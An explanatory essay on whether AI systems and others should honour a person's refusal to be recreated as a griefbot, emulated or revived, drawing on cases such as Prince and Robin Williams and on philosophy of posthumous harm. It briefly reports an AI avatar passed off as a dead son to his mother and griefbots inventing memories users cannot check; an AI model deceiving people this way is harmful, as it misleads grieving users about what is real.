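# Should future AI systems honour a person's wish never to be revived or reconstructed?

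## What it would mean to bring someone back, and to refuse

In debates about using technology to bring back the dead, a refusal is a person's wish, stated while alive and competent, that nobody revive or reconstruct them after they die. For a long time this wish made little practical difference. Cryonics organisations have stored a small number of bodies since the 1960s in the hope of later revival, but anyone who disliked the idea could choose not to sign up. In the 2010s programmers began to build chatbots that imitate a particular dead person from the messages they left, which can be done without that person ever signing up. Almost anyone who owns a phone now leaves enough material to build one. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a person's refusal should stop people or AI systems from using that material.

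The actor Robin Williams, who died in August 2014, left a well-known instruction of this sort. Through a trust, he gave the rights to his name, signature, photographs and likeness to the Windfall Foundation, a charity he had created. For 25 years nobody may use his image in advertisements, or as a hologram in films and television shows, according to Harvard Law School's *Robin Williams’ Publicity Rights* (2015). The foundation may then exploit the rights for the 45 years they have left under California law, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Williams’ kids and wife continue the fight in San Francisco Superior Court*.

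A studio that put a digital Williams into a sequel before 2039 would plainly breach the restriction. A fan who makes a free video may not, since the terms concern commercial use. Such videos have spread. In October 2025 his daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending them to her and wrote that they were not what he would want, and in August 2026 she and her brothers reopened his Instagram account, partly as a place for authentic clips, as ABC News' *Why Robin Williams' kids revived his Instagram account* (2026) reports. The terms also seem not to cover a private chatbot that a friend builds from old emails, or a machine with a mind like his. The comedian Whoopi Goldberg has a blunter clause in her will. "I don’t want to be a hologram," she told viewers, as quoted in EURweb's *Whoopi Goldberg’s Will Has Hologram Clause*. But a hologram is only one technology, and most families would now choose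 a different one.

"Bringing back" can mean at least four things. The only one that exists today is a chatbot made from the person's messages and recordings. The others are a much richer reconstruction by a future AI, a working computer model of the person's brain, and the revival of a stored body.

### How people make griefbots

Griefbots, also called deadbots or ghostbots, are chatbots or avatars that imitate one dead person. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) traces them to the mid-2010s. In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. In 2021 Joshua Barbeau became widely known for using an online service, Project December, to talk with a simulation of his fiancée eight years after her death. OpenAI, which supplied the underlying language model, temporarily cut off the service, citing concern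 about bots that mimic real people without their explicit consent.

The maker of a reconstruction starts by gathering material such as social media posts, emails, texts, photographs, video and voice recordings. Years of messages help, but a paragraph describing the person can be enough. For *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues asked 16 bereaved volunteers to briefly describe someone they had lost, including their relationship and the person's character and way of talking. A researcher gave GPT-4 this description, without any of the dead person's own messages, and told it to answer as that person. The researcher then lightly edited the replies and passed them on by hand. One man said afterwards that it felt as if he were really talking with his grandfather.

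That technique is prompting, the cheapest way to make a language model talk like someone. The model doesn't change. It continues the conversation in whatever way its training makes likely, given the description at the top. Retrieval adds a searchable store of the person's messages. When the user types something, software finds the few old messages closest to it in meaning and inserts them into the prompt, so a question about a holiday brings up what the person once wrote about that holiday. Fine-tuning changes the model. The maker trains it further on the person's own exchanges, adjusting its internal weights until the replies the person really sent become more probable. This can capture rhythm and pet phrases, but it is a less dependable way to store facts. A maker can combine all three techniques.

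A simulation's voice and face are created separately. A voice-cloning program extracts a speaker's distinctive features from recordings, then reads out any text in that voice. Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had each talked to a simulation of someone dead for at least a month. Some had cloned voices from recordings the person left, which often took a lot of time and technical effort. Avatar software similarly recreates a face from photographs or video, and moves the mouth and head to match the sound.

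The words can also come from a person rather than a language model. Christopher Pelkey died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona in 2021. For the gunman's sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's family made an avatar of him from family photos and a YouTube video, and his sister, Stacey Wales, wrote its script. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports that she told a Harvard panel she had left out anything she was not sure he would have said, including forgiveness for the gunman. Spitale and Germani nevertheless describe the avatar's words as forgiving, which suggests that even a careful scriptwriter has little control over what an audience hears. An appeals court overturned the sentence in September 2026 because the trial judge had relied on the video.

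### What a griefbot invents

A program that could only repeat old messages would fail after a question or two, so a conversational griefbot has to produce sentences its subject never said or wrote. When the records don't contain an answer, the model generates what a similar person would probably have said.

One of Li and Lan's interviewees showed an old photograph to a simulation of her grandmother. The program replied that the day had been windy, and that the granddaughter had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. She did not remember this, and could not tell from the reply whether she had forgotten it or the program had made it up. Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, has since named this harm "mnemonic distortion". SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) discusses her paper alongside the scarf story.

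Survivors also introduce distortions. The same woman kept private family matters from the bot because she believed that family shame should not be spread. Another user said she would gradually forget her father's stern side, because she did not want him to become like that. When the bot sounded wrong, she corrected it: "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." The resulting bot combines the records, what the model learned about fathers in general and the daughter's preferences, and it is not clear that anyone could separate these afterwards.

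The volunteers whom Manning and colleagues observed cared more about whether a line felt right than whether it was correct. One man stopped believing in the imitation of his stepfather because of a single greeting, although the program had the stepfather's background right. Both studies were small and drew on people willing to talk to such a program, so they show what can happen but give little evidence of how often. Still, they cast doubt on the idea that market pressure will make griefbots more accurate. Customers may pay for a warm imitation, and a person who was not especially warm has some reason to object to being portrayed that way.

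### What is on sale in 2026

On the same panel as Wales, Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School mentioned Seance AI and Re;memory, startups that charge to make a chatbot or avatar from a dead relative's photos, videos, posts and emails. HereAfter AI and StoryFile work from interviews the person gave while alive. StoryFile plays back recorded video, which leaves far less room for invention. Some firms sell to the living. 2wai lets celebrities make their own avatars on a phone and planned to offer the same to everyone else, according to Axios' *Deepfaked after death* (2025). Spitale and Germani give prices from a few dollars for a text session to thousands for a custom video avatar. In China, a simple moving, speaking picture has cost as little as 20 yuan, about three dollars.

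The most realistic avatars can be mistaken for a living person. The Star's *Grief meets AI with lifelike avatars* describes one that the Chinese company Super Brain made of a man who had died in a car accident. His elderly mother took it for her son on a video call, which other relatives had approached the company to arrange. The founder called the deception a "well-intentioned lie" and said that he always obtains the family's consent, but the article does not mention the son's consent.

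A refusal addressed to griefbot companies like these would miss much of what people do, because people can recreate someone without them. Of Li and Lan's 26 users, 20 had used a general-purpose chatbot such as Doubao, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, alone or with another app.

### Richer reconstructions, emulated brains and frozen bodies

A far more capable AI might attempt a fuller reconstruction than a griefbot. If it had every surviving trace of a person, including correspondence, photographs, medical files, location logs, perhaps a genome, and what other people had written or could remember about them, it could search for the personality that best accounts for all of it, much as a historian infers motives from documents. The result might reproduce opinions the person never wrote down, or an illness they had hidden. But different minds could have left the same traces, and no amount of intelligence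 would remove that limit. Nobody has built such a reconstruction, and people dispute how close one could come and whether a close one would be the same person.

Brain emulation starts from the brain itself rather than from records. The idea is to preserve a brain, scan it finely enough to map its cells and their connections, work out how each part responds to its inputs, and run a computer model that behaves as that brain did. No one has emulated a human brain. It has something like 86 billion neurons, each with many connections, and a map of the wiring alone would not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience.

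Cryonics is the storage of a body, or only the head or brain, at very low temperature after legal death. Usually, as soon as possible after a doctor pronounces death, a team cools the body and replaces much of the blood with a chemical solution that works somewhat like antifreeze. Ordinary freezing forms ice crystals that tear tissue, but with enough of the solution, tissue can set into a glass-like solid instead. The team then puts the body in liquid nitrogen at about −196 °C, where chemical change almost stops.

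Cryonics preserves, at best, the structure of the brain. Cryonicists hope that memory and character lie in the arrangement of brain cells and their connections, that enough of this arrangement survives, and that some later technology could repair it. That technology would have to deal with whatever killed the person, the damage from lack of oxygen before cooling, the toxicity of the preservation solution, and cracks from the cold. No one has revived a human being from cryonic storage or knows how to.

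Stored brains also make it harder to separate revival from emulation. A future technician who could not repair a preserved brain might scan it instead, so someone who objects only to waking up in a body has not clearly objected to waking up in a computer.

### What a person might be refusing

People who say "don't bring me back" may be refusing any of at least three things: the use of their data, the use of their face and voice, or living again. Someone could easily refuse one of these and accept another.

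Spitale and Germani imagine someone who would be happy for relatives to read a diary after the funeral, but not for an AI to generate new statements from it in the diarist's name. That person accepts access to the diary and objects only to one use of it. Someone else might want their messages deleted, whatever anyone planned to do with them. Neither wish about data would have stopped the griefbots that Manning and colleagues made, because those drew entirely on survivors' memories.

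Williams and Goldberg had face and voice in mind. An actor's likeness can be copied from films anyone can watch, without any private records, while a typed chatbot can draw on a lifetime of private letters without showing a face. A person might also accept a program that talks about them in the third person, as an archivist would, but refuse one that talks as them in the first person. Manning and colleagues tested both versions, and the distinction did not hold up well in use. Several volunteers began calling the third-person narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself.

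Refusing to live again is a different kind of refusal. A current griefbot gives its subject no further life, so a person who feels that one life is enough has no reason on that ground to object to it. Cryonic revival might give them the further life they did not want. So might an emulation, if it is conscious and if it is them. *Governing ghostbots* (Harbinja, Edwards and McVey, 2023) proposes an enforceable "do not bot me" clause for wills. The phrase fits a chatbot well, but it is unclear whether it fits an emulated brain.

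People's reasons for refusing help to settle which object they mean. Privacy is a common reason, and a stronger one as the technology improves. A crude chatbot repeats what a survivor typed into it, but a rich reconstruction could infer what the person had kept from everyone.

Being made to say things is another, and it behaves in nearly the opposite way. Johnni Medina, who works in communications at Pace University, told Axios that they would hate to be murdered and then have their likeness used to argue for the killer's execution. Medina's point was that loved ones do not know exactly how one feels about things. A better model would put fewer false words in a dead person's mouth, and a perfect emulation, if there could be one, would presumably speak for itself. (It might still say things under pressure from whoever ran the computer.)

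Other reasons have little to do with accuracy. Religious people may hold that only God should raise the dead, or that a body should be buried or cremated undisturbed. Some worry about the people they leave. One of Manning and colleagues' volunteers, moved by her own conversation with an imitation of her grandmother, feared that her brother could become addicted to seeking answers from it. Some feel that their life is complete and that more of it would not be an improvement. And some fear waking in a future where everyone they loved might be dead, their skills might be worthless, and strangers would have complete power over them, including the power not to let them die again. This last fear applies fully to revival and emulation but hardly at all to a chatbot.

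A short sentence in a will may leave much to interpret, and interpreting it requires some view of why it should count. One view is that a refusal is binding because people have a stake in what happens after their death, so the living should follow it much as they follow a will. Others hold that only the living have claims, so a refusal matters only through its effects on them. A third group would give the survivors a share in the decision, because the relationship was also theirs and they wrote half of the messages. A fourth view, chiefly about cryonics and emulation, is that bringing someone back may be a rescue. If the process would really return a dead person to life, honouring an old refusal might leave someone dead who would have been glad of the revival once awake.

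## The view that a refusal binds

If ignoring a person's refusal is wrong because of what it does to them, the wrong is done to someone who is already dead. Epicurus thought the dead could not be harmed, because they no longer exist. Anyone who holds that a refusal binds must therefore explain how the dead can be wronged. They must also explain why the person's wish should prevail, which does not follow from showing that the dead can be wronged.

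### How a later event can harm someone who has died

The usual answer to Epicurus comes from two American philosophers, Joel Feinberg in *Harm to Others* (1984) and George Pitcher in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984). Both conceded that nobody can harm a corpse. On their account, the victim is the person as she was when alive, and the harm is the defeat of an interest she had then. A posthumous interest is an interest in what happens after one's death, such as a parent's interest in what becomes of her children.

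Feinberg started from harms that people never feel. If someone slanders a man in a distant town and he never hears of it, the slander still damages his reputation there, and he has a stake in his reputation. Similarly, if a woman gives thirty years to building an institution and it collapses shortly before she dies, most people would call that a misfortune for her, even if her friends keep the news from her. Feinberg asked why it should stop being a misfortune for her if the collapse comes shortly after her death instead, since her experience is the same in both cases.

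It is unclear when a person is harmed if her wish is ignored after her death. After she dies there is no one to harm, and before she dies the harmful event has not happened, so the harm seems to need a cause that works backwards. Pitcher replied that a later event can make something true of an earlier time without causing anything in it. If the world had blown up during the term of Ronald Reagan's successor, that would have made it true during Reagan's own term that he was the last president but one. Similarly, if someone built a griefbot in 2040 of a woman who died in 2030, that would make it true during her life that her wish to be left alone was going to fail. Feinberg accepted the odd consequence that such a person is in a harmed state from the time she first has the interest, although nobody could know it. This may be less odd than it sounds, since a runner who trains for a race that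 the organisers will cancel is wasting her effort now, whatever she believes.

Not every wish can work like this. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness and strongly wanting her to recover. If she recovers years later, when he has forgotten her, his life doesn't go any better. An interest has to be connected to the person's own life for its defeat to harm them. A refusal passes this test easily, since it concerns what others do with one's own words, face or mind. A wish that nobody ever make a griefbot of anyone would probably fail it.

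Feinberg and Pitcher give a refusal some weight, but a person's interests vary in strength, and other people's interests often outweigh them. Someone who found holograms slightly tasteless had only a small interest in not becoming one. A refusal settles the matter only if it counts as a decision that was the person's to make.

### Why an earlier choice might keep its authority

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known argument for this view in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He wrote about dementia and advance directives, the instructions a competent person gives about how others should treat them once they can no longer decide. He discussed Margo, a real Alzheimer's patient whom a medical student had described. She was cheerful, seemed to enjoy mystery novels though she skipped about in them, and painted much the same picture every day. Dworkin supposed that when she was well she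 had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness, and that she later developed such an illness. He thought her doctors should obey the directive and let her die, even though she was content.

Dworkin's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in things that feel good, like Margo's novels. Critical interests are in one's life going well by one's own standards, such as by raising children decently, keeping a faith, or ending in a way that fits the rest. One reason to respect people's choices about their own lives is that they usually know what is good for them. On that view a directive is weak, because the signer was guessing about a condition she had never been in. Dworkin preferred another reason, that people are entitled to shape their lives by their own values even when they choose badly. Only someone who can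 still take a view of her life as a whole can exercise that right. Margo no longer could, so her earlier decision stood, whatever she now wanted, unless she had changed her mind while still competent.

The argument about Margo extends easily to the dead. The wish "I want my life to be over when it is over" is as clear an example of a critical interest as any, and a dead person cannot revise it.

In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser attacked the argument. She pointed out that many people take life a day at a time and have no overall conception of it for a directive to protect. Those who do sign a directive often know little about the condition it covers, and nobody checks that they understand it, as a doctor would before an operation. Her main objection was that letting Margo die for the sake of what she once valued neglects the patient she is now, who may have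 little in common with the person who signed.

Dworkin's side can answer some of this. People without a grand conception of their lives needn't sign anything, and everyone marries and has children without knowing much about what will follow. Dresser's objection about the patient in the bed is much harder to answer, and many readers have sided with her on it. But a griefbot involves no such patient. Only the survivors' happiness could depend on overriding the refusal, and their claims are of a different kind. Dresser's objection would apply in full if a future clinic woke someone from storage or started an emulation of them, because the person who woke might be glad of it.

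Her complaint about ignorance applies much better here. Someone who refused "holograms" in 2018 had a stage illusion in mind, and may have had no view about a program that answers emails. That year the singer Sting told a reporter that his will would forbid anyone to turn him into a hologram. He was thinking of Roy Orbison, who died in 1988 and whose hologram was about to go on tour. "Roy wouldn't have even known about it," he said, according to the Associated Press' *Sheila E* (2018). Such ignorance makes refusals vague, and it also means that most of the dead never had the chance to refuse.

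It is probably best to interpret a vague refusal by the reason behind it. Sting told the same reporter that he objects to singing alongside whoever a promoter picks. If that is his reason, a synthetic duet would offend him as much as a hologram, but a private chatbot might not offend him at all. The drawback is that the person interpreting the refusal will often want a particular answer.

### Wills, funerals and organs

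People already act as if Epicurus were wrong, as National Magazine's *The right to stay dead* points out. Its author, a Canadian lawyer who spent a career on disputed estates, notes that people can give binding instructions about their property and their kidneys, and that families carry out funeral wishes for someone who will never know whether they did. Yet in most of Canada nobody can say "one enforceable word" about what happens to their face and voice. The author finds this absurd, but whether it is depends on why people honour the older kinds of instruction.

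A refusal of reconstruction resembles a will in that a competent person gives an instruction that takes effect after death and binds even disappointed relatives. But a will transfers property to a new owner, who has a strong reason to see it carried out, and a refusal has no such beneficiary. Wills also serve the living, who would save less and quarrel more without them, so the practice could survive even if the dead had no interests. And courts are wary of wills that only destroy. In 1975 a Missouri appeals court stopped an executor from demolishing a sound house in St Louis, as its late owner had directed, because the demolition would have harmed the neighbours and the estate and helped no one. A refusal of reconstruction has a stronger claim than that owner's instruction, because honouring it doesn't require destroying the person's letters or photographs.

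Funeral wishes are a closer comparison, because they concern the person rather than their possessions, and people often have religious reasons for them. Survivors must do something with a body within days, though, and once they have buried or cremated it, the question is mostly settled. Nobody has to make a griefbot, but anyone with the material can make one even fifty years later. A refusal therefore requires less of survivors at the time and has to hold for far longer.

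The most useful comparison is with organ refusal, because honouring it can mean that someone else dies. If doctors leave a healthy kidney in a dead man because he refused donation, while someone on the waiting list dies, it is hard to see why a survivor's wish for conversation should override a refusal of reconstruction. Some philosophers, including John Harris, deny that organ refusals should bind. Harris argued that the needs of the living should generally prevail and that organs should be available automatically. Others would say that organ refusal protects the body in particular, and that a way of talking is not part of the body. A refusal of reconstruction is also harder to enforce. A kidney is usable for only hours and must be removed by a surgical team willing to do it, while a person's messages remain on the phones of everyone who received them.

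### Consent from both sides

Writers on griefbots more often start from consent than from harm. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) propose a principle of mutual consent, under which both the person whose messages are used to make the bot (the "data donor") and the person meant to talk to it (the "service interactant") should agree. They illustrate the principle with invented companies.

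One of these, MaNana, lets Bianca upload the messages of her grandmother Laura, who died before such services were well known and so never could agree to it. The bot reproduces Laura's dialect and even her typing errors. After the free trial it starts to show advertisements, and one evening, while Bianca is cooking carbonara from Laura's recipe, it recommends a delivery service instead. Another company, Stay, sells a bot to Henry, who is dying and wants his grandchildren to know him. He tells nobody and pays for twenty years in advance. His son ignores the link and keeps getting reminders, some of them written by the bot. His daughter talks to the bot until the conversations exhaust her. She asks the company to turn it off, but the company refuses because its contract was with Henry.

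Bianca agreed without Laura's consent, and Henry agreed without his children's. Nowaczyk-Basińska told the University of Cambridge that the rights of both sides should be "equally safeguarded". The natural way to do that is to give each side a veto, as people who think a refusal binds want.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's paper is less strict than the name of its principle, mutual consent, suggests. Where they state the principle, they specify only what the user must agree to. They want designers to encourage people to record their consent while alive. But they reject an outright ban on recreating relatives and friends, which Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi had proposed, partly because a company would struggle to verify that the dead person had consented. They would rather the service ask its customers questions, such as whether the person ever left instructions about their belongings. Spitale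 and Germani are stricter. They take mutual consent to require the dead person's agreement, and they list intent before death as a separate condition for an acceptable griefbot.

Under the strict reading, which is an opt-in rule, an explicit refusal adds little because silence already counts as a no. Under the gentler reading a refusal matters a great deal, but Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska do not specify what the service should do if a customer answers the prompts with "Yes, she told me never to do this." Their worry about verification is a fair objection to demanding proof of consent from every customer, but it has much less force once a customer has admitted to a refusal, because there is nothing left to verify.

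### Why refusing may count for more than asking

The case of Henry's children shows why the wishes of the dead should not all be treated alike. Henry's request took up his children's time and attention for as long as the contract ran. If he had refused to become a bot, they could have complied by doing nothing.

Medical practice also gives a refusal more weight than a request. A competent adult can refuse an operation that would save her life, and the surgeon must accept that, but she can't oblige him to perform one he thinks useless. In Britain, families sometimes block an organ donation that the dead person had agreed to, and doctors generally give way, but hardly anyone thinks a family should be able to donate the organs of someone who had refused.

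The living can also honour a billion refusals at once, whereas a billion requests for upkeep and conversation would compete for money and listeners. And it is easier to correct the mistake of not making a griefbot than the mistake of making one. If a family doesn't make a griefbot and later finds a letter saying that their mother would have liked one, they can still make it, provided they kept the messages. If they make it and then find a letter forbidding it, they can delete the program, but they will already have heard it, and there may be copies.

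All this assumes that abstaining is easy, but it may be hard for survivors. The lawyer in National Magazine imagines a woman whose husband dies suddenly, leaving her with two small children. At three in the morning she feeds an app their wedding and birthday videos and his saved voicemails, and soon the children are saying goodnight to a simulation of him that replies. The lawyer can't say with certainty that this is wrong. The article doesn't address whether it would be wrong if the husband had told her never to do it.

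She would still have the videos and the voicemails, but she would lose something that answers her, and for a mother alone with two children that could be a serious loss. The author suspects that the children would lose more by having it, because after a year of goodnights they might remember the machine instead of the man. This is a plausible guess, but Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska found scarcely any research on children who use AI while grieving. The author then proposes a national register of refusals, as binding as a clause in a will, and maintains that it would not forbid a grieving mother anything. That can't be right, because if her husband were on the register, she would be forbidden a machine that answers as him.

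The claim that a refusal only asks others to abstain is weakest where survivors supply the material themselves, as Manning and colleagues' volunteers did. Honouring a refusal would have restricted how they used their own memories in private. No one thinks a dead woman could forbid her granddaughter to imagine what she would have said, or to write it down as a story. A chatbot does more than imagination, because it can surprise the person who set it up, but the difference is one of degree.

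A refusal should override the wishes of an advertiser, a film studio or a stranger with a fan account, who give up very little by respecting it. It should normally override those of a relative who wants to load a lifetime of private letters into a commercial service. It gives the granddaughter with her own memories a strong reason to stop, but probably not a decisive one. The argument is weaker still for cryonics and emulation, because anyone who believes the process would return a living person will not agree that doing nothing is the cautious choice.

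### Prince and the Super Bowl

The musician Prince died in April 2016, reportedly without a will. In February 2018 the website TMZ reported that Justin Timberlake would perform with a hologram of Prince in the Super Bowl halftime show in Minneapolis, Prince's home city. Within hours people were circulating a 1998 Guitar World interview in which Prince had called such things demonic.

What Prince refused is less clear than the headlines suggested. In the exchange reproduced in Okayplayer's *'It Really Is Demonic'*, the interviewer said that digital editing now made it possible to jam with any artist from the past, and asked whether Prince would consider it. "Certainly not," Prince replied. If he had been meant to play with Duke Ellington, he said, they would have lived in the same age. So far, Prince has only declined to use dead artists, which is compatible with not caring what anyone does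 with him after his death.

But he went on, and The Fader's *Prince hated holograms before they were even invented* (2018) prints the rest. Unprompted, he brought up "Free as a Bird", the 1995 single that the surviving Beatles built around an old recording of John Lennon. They had manipulated Lennon's voice to have him "singing from across the grave", Prince said, and "that'll never happen to me". That is more a prediction than an instruction, though he said preventing it was another reason he wanted artistic control. Ultimate Classic Rock's *‘There Is No Hologram’* quotes the same answer but leaves out the Lennon passage without marking the cut, so its readers missed the only part about what might happen to Prince himself after his death.

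Prince did act on the worry, however. In another interview that year, with Addicted to Noise (1998), he would not let the journalist tape him. His lawyer said that a tape "creates software that can be used by others", and that Prince was concerned about uses of his image, likeness and voice that nobody had originally intended.

The nearest thing to a plain refusal comes from the drummer Sheila E., Prince's former fiancée and longtime collaborator. When the rumour broke, she wrote on Twitter that he had told her never to let anyone make a hologram of him, and she told the Associated Press that his reasons were religious. Entertainment Tonight's *Sheila E. Says Prince Called Holograms ‘Demonic,’ Talks Conversation With Justin Timberlake* (2018) gives her fuller account, in which he asked her to make sure of this if she was still around. This is one friend's memory of a private conversation,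 but it fits what he said and did in 1998. In the same interview she added her own objection that a hologram would have been "too soon", which would stop applying with time.

Timberlake's team contacted her, and after she and Timberlake talked, she announced that there would be no hologram. None appeared, though Ultimate Classic Rock notes that nobody ever confirmed a plan for one. Timberlake sang "I Would Die 4 U" at a piano while giant images of Prince appeared behind him. VICE described the performance as a duet from beyond the grave.

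Timberlake kept to the refusal as Sheila E. remembered its wording, but he came close to going against the reason behind it. Prince had objected to "Free as a Bird", which involved no hologram, because the Beatles had added new performances to a recording of a dead man's voice. In Timberlake's defence, the screens showed Prince as he had been and gave him no new words. On balance, the show seems to have stopped just short of a breach. Most of those arguing about it had read only part of Prince's 1998 answer, though reasonable people who had read all of it could still disagree.

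Prince's refusal had an effect because a well-known friend repeated it in public, to a performer who cared what his fans thought. She had no evident legal power to stop the show. Prince's relatives controlled his estate, and his sister Tyka Nelson had said the year before that a hologram would be acceptable if it was excellent. An ordinary person who tells one friend "never do this to me" has no such audience to help enforce the wish.

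The question came up again in August 2026, when the estate released *Timeless*, an album of ten previously unheard recordings from 1977 to 2016. Some fans became convinced that one song, "Calabama", involved AI. Viply's *Prince-Nachlass weist KI-Vorwürfe um 'Timeless' zurück* (2026) reports that the estate rejected the charge. Prince's 1998 answer applies more directly to that accusation than to anything Timberlake did, because his own example was a manipulated voice.

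## The view that only the living have claims

When Sheila E. spoke up for Prince in 2018, she was carrying out his request, though he could no longer know or care. Some philosophers think she could not have owed him this, because he no longer existed. Most of them do not conclude that people may ignore last wishes. They think the reasons for honouring a refusal come from the living, and that these reasons are usually good but sometimes no longer apply.

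### The argument from Epicurus

Epicurus argued that nobody should fear death because, as Rubio quotes him in *Death's Shadow Lightened*, "when we are here, death is not", and by the time it comes we no longer exist. Heathwood's *Posthumous Harm* (2025) extends this reasoning to events after death. Harm needs a subject, someone for whom things go worse. A person who has died no longer exists, so she cannot be a subject. Nothing people do after her death can therefore harm her, including making a griefbot she refused.

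The first premise should require a victim to exist at the time of the bad thing itself, but not at the time of its cause. Philosophers call this the existence requirement. Suppose a company dumps toxic waste near a house, and a child born there two years later falls ill. The dumping harmed the child, who did not exist when it happened but did exist during the illness.

The second premise assumes that there is no afterlife and that a corpse is not a person. Anyone who believes that the dead live on elsewhere can reject it. For them, the claims of the dead pose no special puzzle, since a griefbot might distress its subject in heaven much as it would on earth. Chan (2023) mentions in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong* that in some African traditions the dead remain members of the community for as long as the living remember them.

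### When the harm would happen

Even if we grant both premises, the argument shows only that events after a person's death do not harm them after death. An Epicurean must also show that these events do not harm the person at any other time. Most of the recent work is on this question, known as the timing problem.

Feinberg and Pitcher say the harm occurs during the person's lifetime. Critics objected that this requires a later event to cause an earlier harm, but Heathwood thinks Pitcher answered them. Heathwood finds it harder to explain what happens when people's wishes change. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son had decided to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. If the man of fifty no longer wants to go, it would be odd to say that staying at home harms him, or that it harmed the boy. But then a wish seems to stop mattering once the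 person no longer has it, and the dead no longer have any wishes.

One reply is that the boy, unlike the dead woman, changed his mind. Heathwood answers that the boy's old wish would matter just as little if he had lost it through a blow to the head. Another reply is that only some wishes are conditional. People who want a walk this evening usually want it only if they still feel like one then, whereas nobody asks for cremation on condition that they still want it once dead. On this view the wishes of the dead still count, but so does the boy's if at six he would have insisted on the ride whatever he felt at fifty, and few parents would feel bound by that wish.

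One could also accept that the boy is harmed but hold that the harm lies in the past, so that posthumous harm is real but makes no difference to what anyone should do now. Heathwood doesn't think the matter is settled, and finds this troubling because so much depends on it. The philosopher Daniel Burkett concludes that if only present desires count, theories of welfare based on pleasure or desire cannot explain what is wrong with AI resurrection.

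The alternatives are stranger. Placing the harm after death requires either a victim who outlasts the person or a harm without a victim. In 1977 Feinberg proposed that the interests themselves were the victims, but he withdrew the idea in 1984 because it treated each interest as a little person. Daniel Sperling suggested a non-material "Human Subject" that always exists, and Christopher Frugé suggested that people continue as abstract objects. It is hard to see how anything could be bad for an abstract object. Frugé has since adopted the view, shared by Harriet Baber, that something can be bad for a person at a time when that person does not exist.

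Other philosophers say that posthumous harm has no date. But a headache is bad for someone while it lasts, and most people would say that ridicule behind a living man's back harms him when it happens. Posthumous harms would then be the only harms without a date, and Heathwood calls that position "dubiously ad hoc".

### Partridge, Callahan and Taylor

In a 1981 reply to Feinberg, the American philosopher Ernest Partridge agreed that slander a man never hears of and slander after his death either both harm him or neither does. With some reluctance, he concluded that neither does, provided the lies make no difference to any moment of the man's life. He thought people resist this conclusion partly because they can't help suspecting that such lies would somehow get back to the man while he was alive.

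Partridge still held that it is wrong to slander the dead or break promises to them. A mature person can see herself from outside, as one person among many, and can care now about events she won't live to see. Such people make wills and extract promises, and they have good reason to want a society that honours both. Alfred Nobel founded his prizes because he trusted later generations to award them. If his family had diverted the money to hospitals and orphanages, Nobel's life would have been the same, but everyone who knew would have had less reason to trust that their own plans would survive them. Partridge wrote on the *Ernest Partridge* page of his website that he had arranged for the site to stay online for ten years after his death.

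In 1987, Joan Callahan attacked the idea that the harm of ignoring a dead person's wishes occurs during that person's lifetime. If a careless undertaker buries a man who wanted cremation, and the harm occurred while the man was alive, then the undertaker seems to have been to blame at that time, before he had done anything. By the same reasoning, some programmers of a griefbot would be to blame before they were born. Raymond Belliotti replied that blame can begin with the act even if the harm came earlier. That seems right, although it means the harm can exist for decades before anyone is to blame for it.

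James Stacey Taylor has taken this view furthest. In a review with the same title as Taylor's book, *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, Olick (2013) sets out Taylor's three claims: death does not harm the person who dies, nothing can harm her afterwards, and nobody can wrong her afterwards. Taylor thinks that a person's well-being consists only of the pleasures and pains she feels. To explain why people believe otherwise, he separates harm *to* a person, which makes her experience worse, from harm *for* a person, which defeats something she cared about. On this account, a griefbot of a woman who had refused one would be a harm for her but not to her. Olick suspects that there is no real difference between the two.

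Taylor would still have doctors record people's wishes about their bodies and follow them unless there is good reason not to. But the need for organs is nearly always a good reason, and Olick wonders whether a refusal to donate would ever prevail. A refusal to be recreated as a griefbot might prevail more often under the same procedure, since a survivor's wish to talk to one is seldom a matter of life and death.

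Walter Ott denies that there are any duties to the dead. In Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*, he considers a man called Jimmy who sells a dead woman's laundromat and squanders the proceeds. Ott writes that saying this harms her as she was when alive is like claiming one can reach back in time and "pop great-granddad on the nose".

### Boonin's reply

The fullest recent answer to this view is David Boonin's book *Dead Wrong* (2019). It opens with Clyfford Still, an abstract painter who wanted his life's work to be kept together in a single museum or not seen at all. The museum opened about thirty years after his death. Boonin thinks this was good for Still, and that selling his roughly 2,400 works around the world would have harmed him.

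The argument begins with a couple, Bob and Carol, who have agreed to be faithful. Carol has an affair, but Bob never finds out or feels any effect of it. Timmerman (2022), in *David Boonin*, describes how Boonin argues that Carol has still harmed Bob, for example by comparing him with Rob, whose life feels identical but whose partner is faithful. If Bob's life is worse than Rob's, Boonin says, the best explanation is that Bob wanted Carol to be faithful and she wasn't. Boonin concludes that thwarting a person's desire harms them, as long as the desire is relevant to their own life. People have desires about what happens after they die, so others can harm them by thwarting those desires.

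Boonin, like Feinberg and Pitcher, places the harm in the person's lifetime, and he answers the objection that this requires backward causation. He argues that if Carol has an affair in another city, it harms Bob the moment it begins, although no physical cause can act instantly across a great distance or backwards in time. The connection between her act and his harm therefore isn't physical causation, so the laws of physics don't rule out such a connection, whether the act is far away or happens after the person's death.

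Timmerman finds that comparison impeccable as a defence of posthumous harm, but adds that it could equally be a reason to doubt that defeated desires harm anyone. He expects the book to persuade mainly those who already feel that Carol harms Bob. Chan is more optimistic, because a reader might reject Boonin's account of harm and still think that breaking a promise is wrong, whether or not the person it was made to is still alive.

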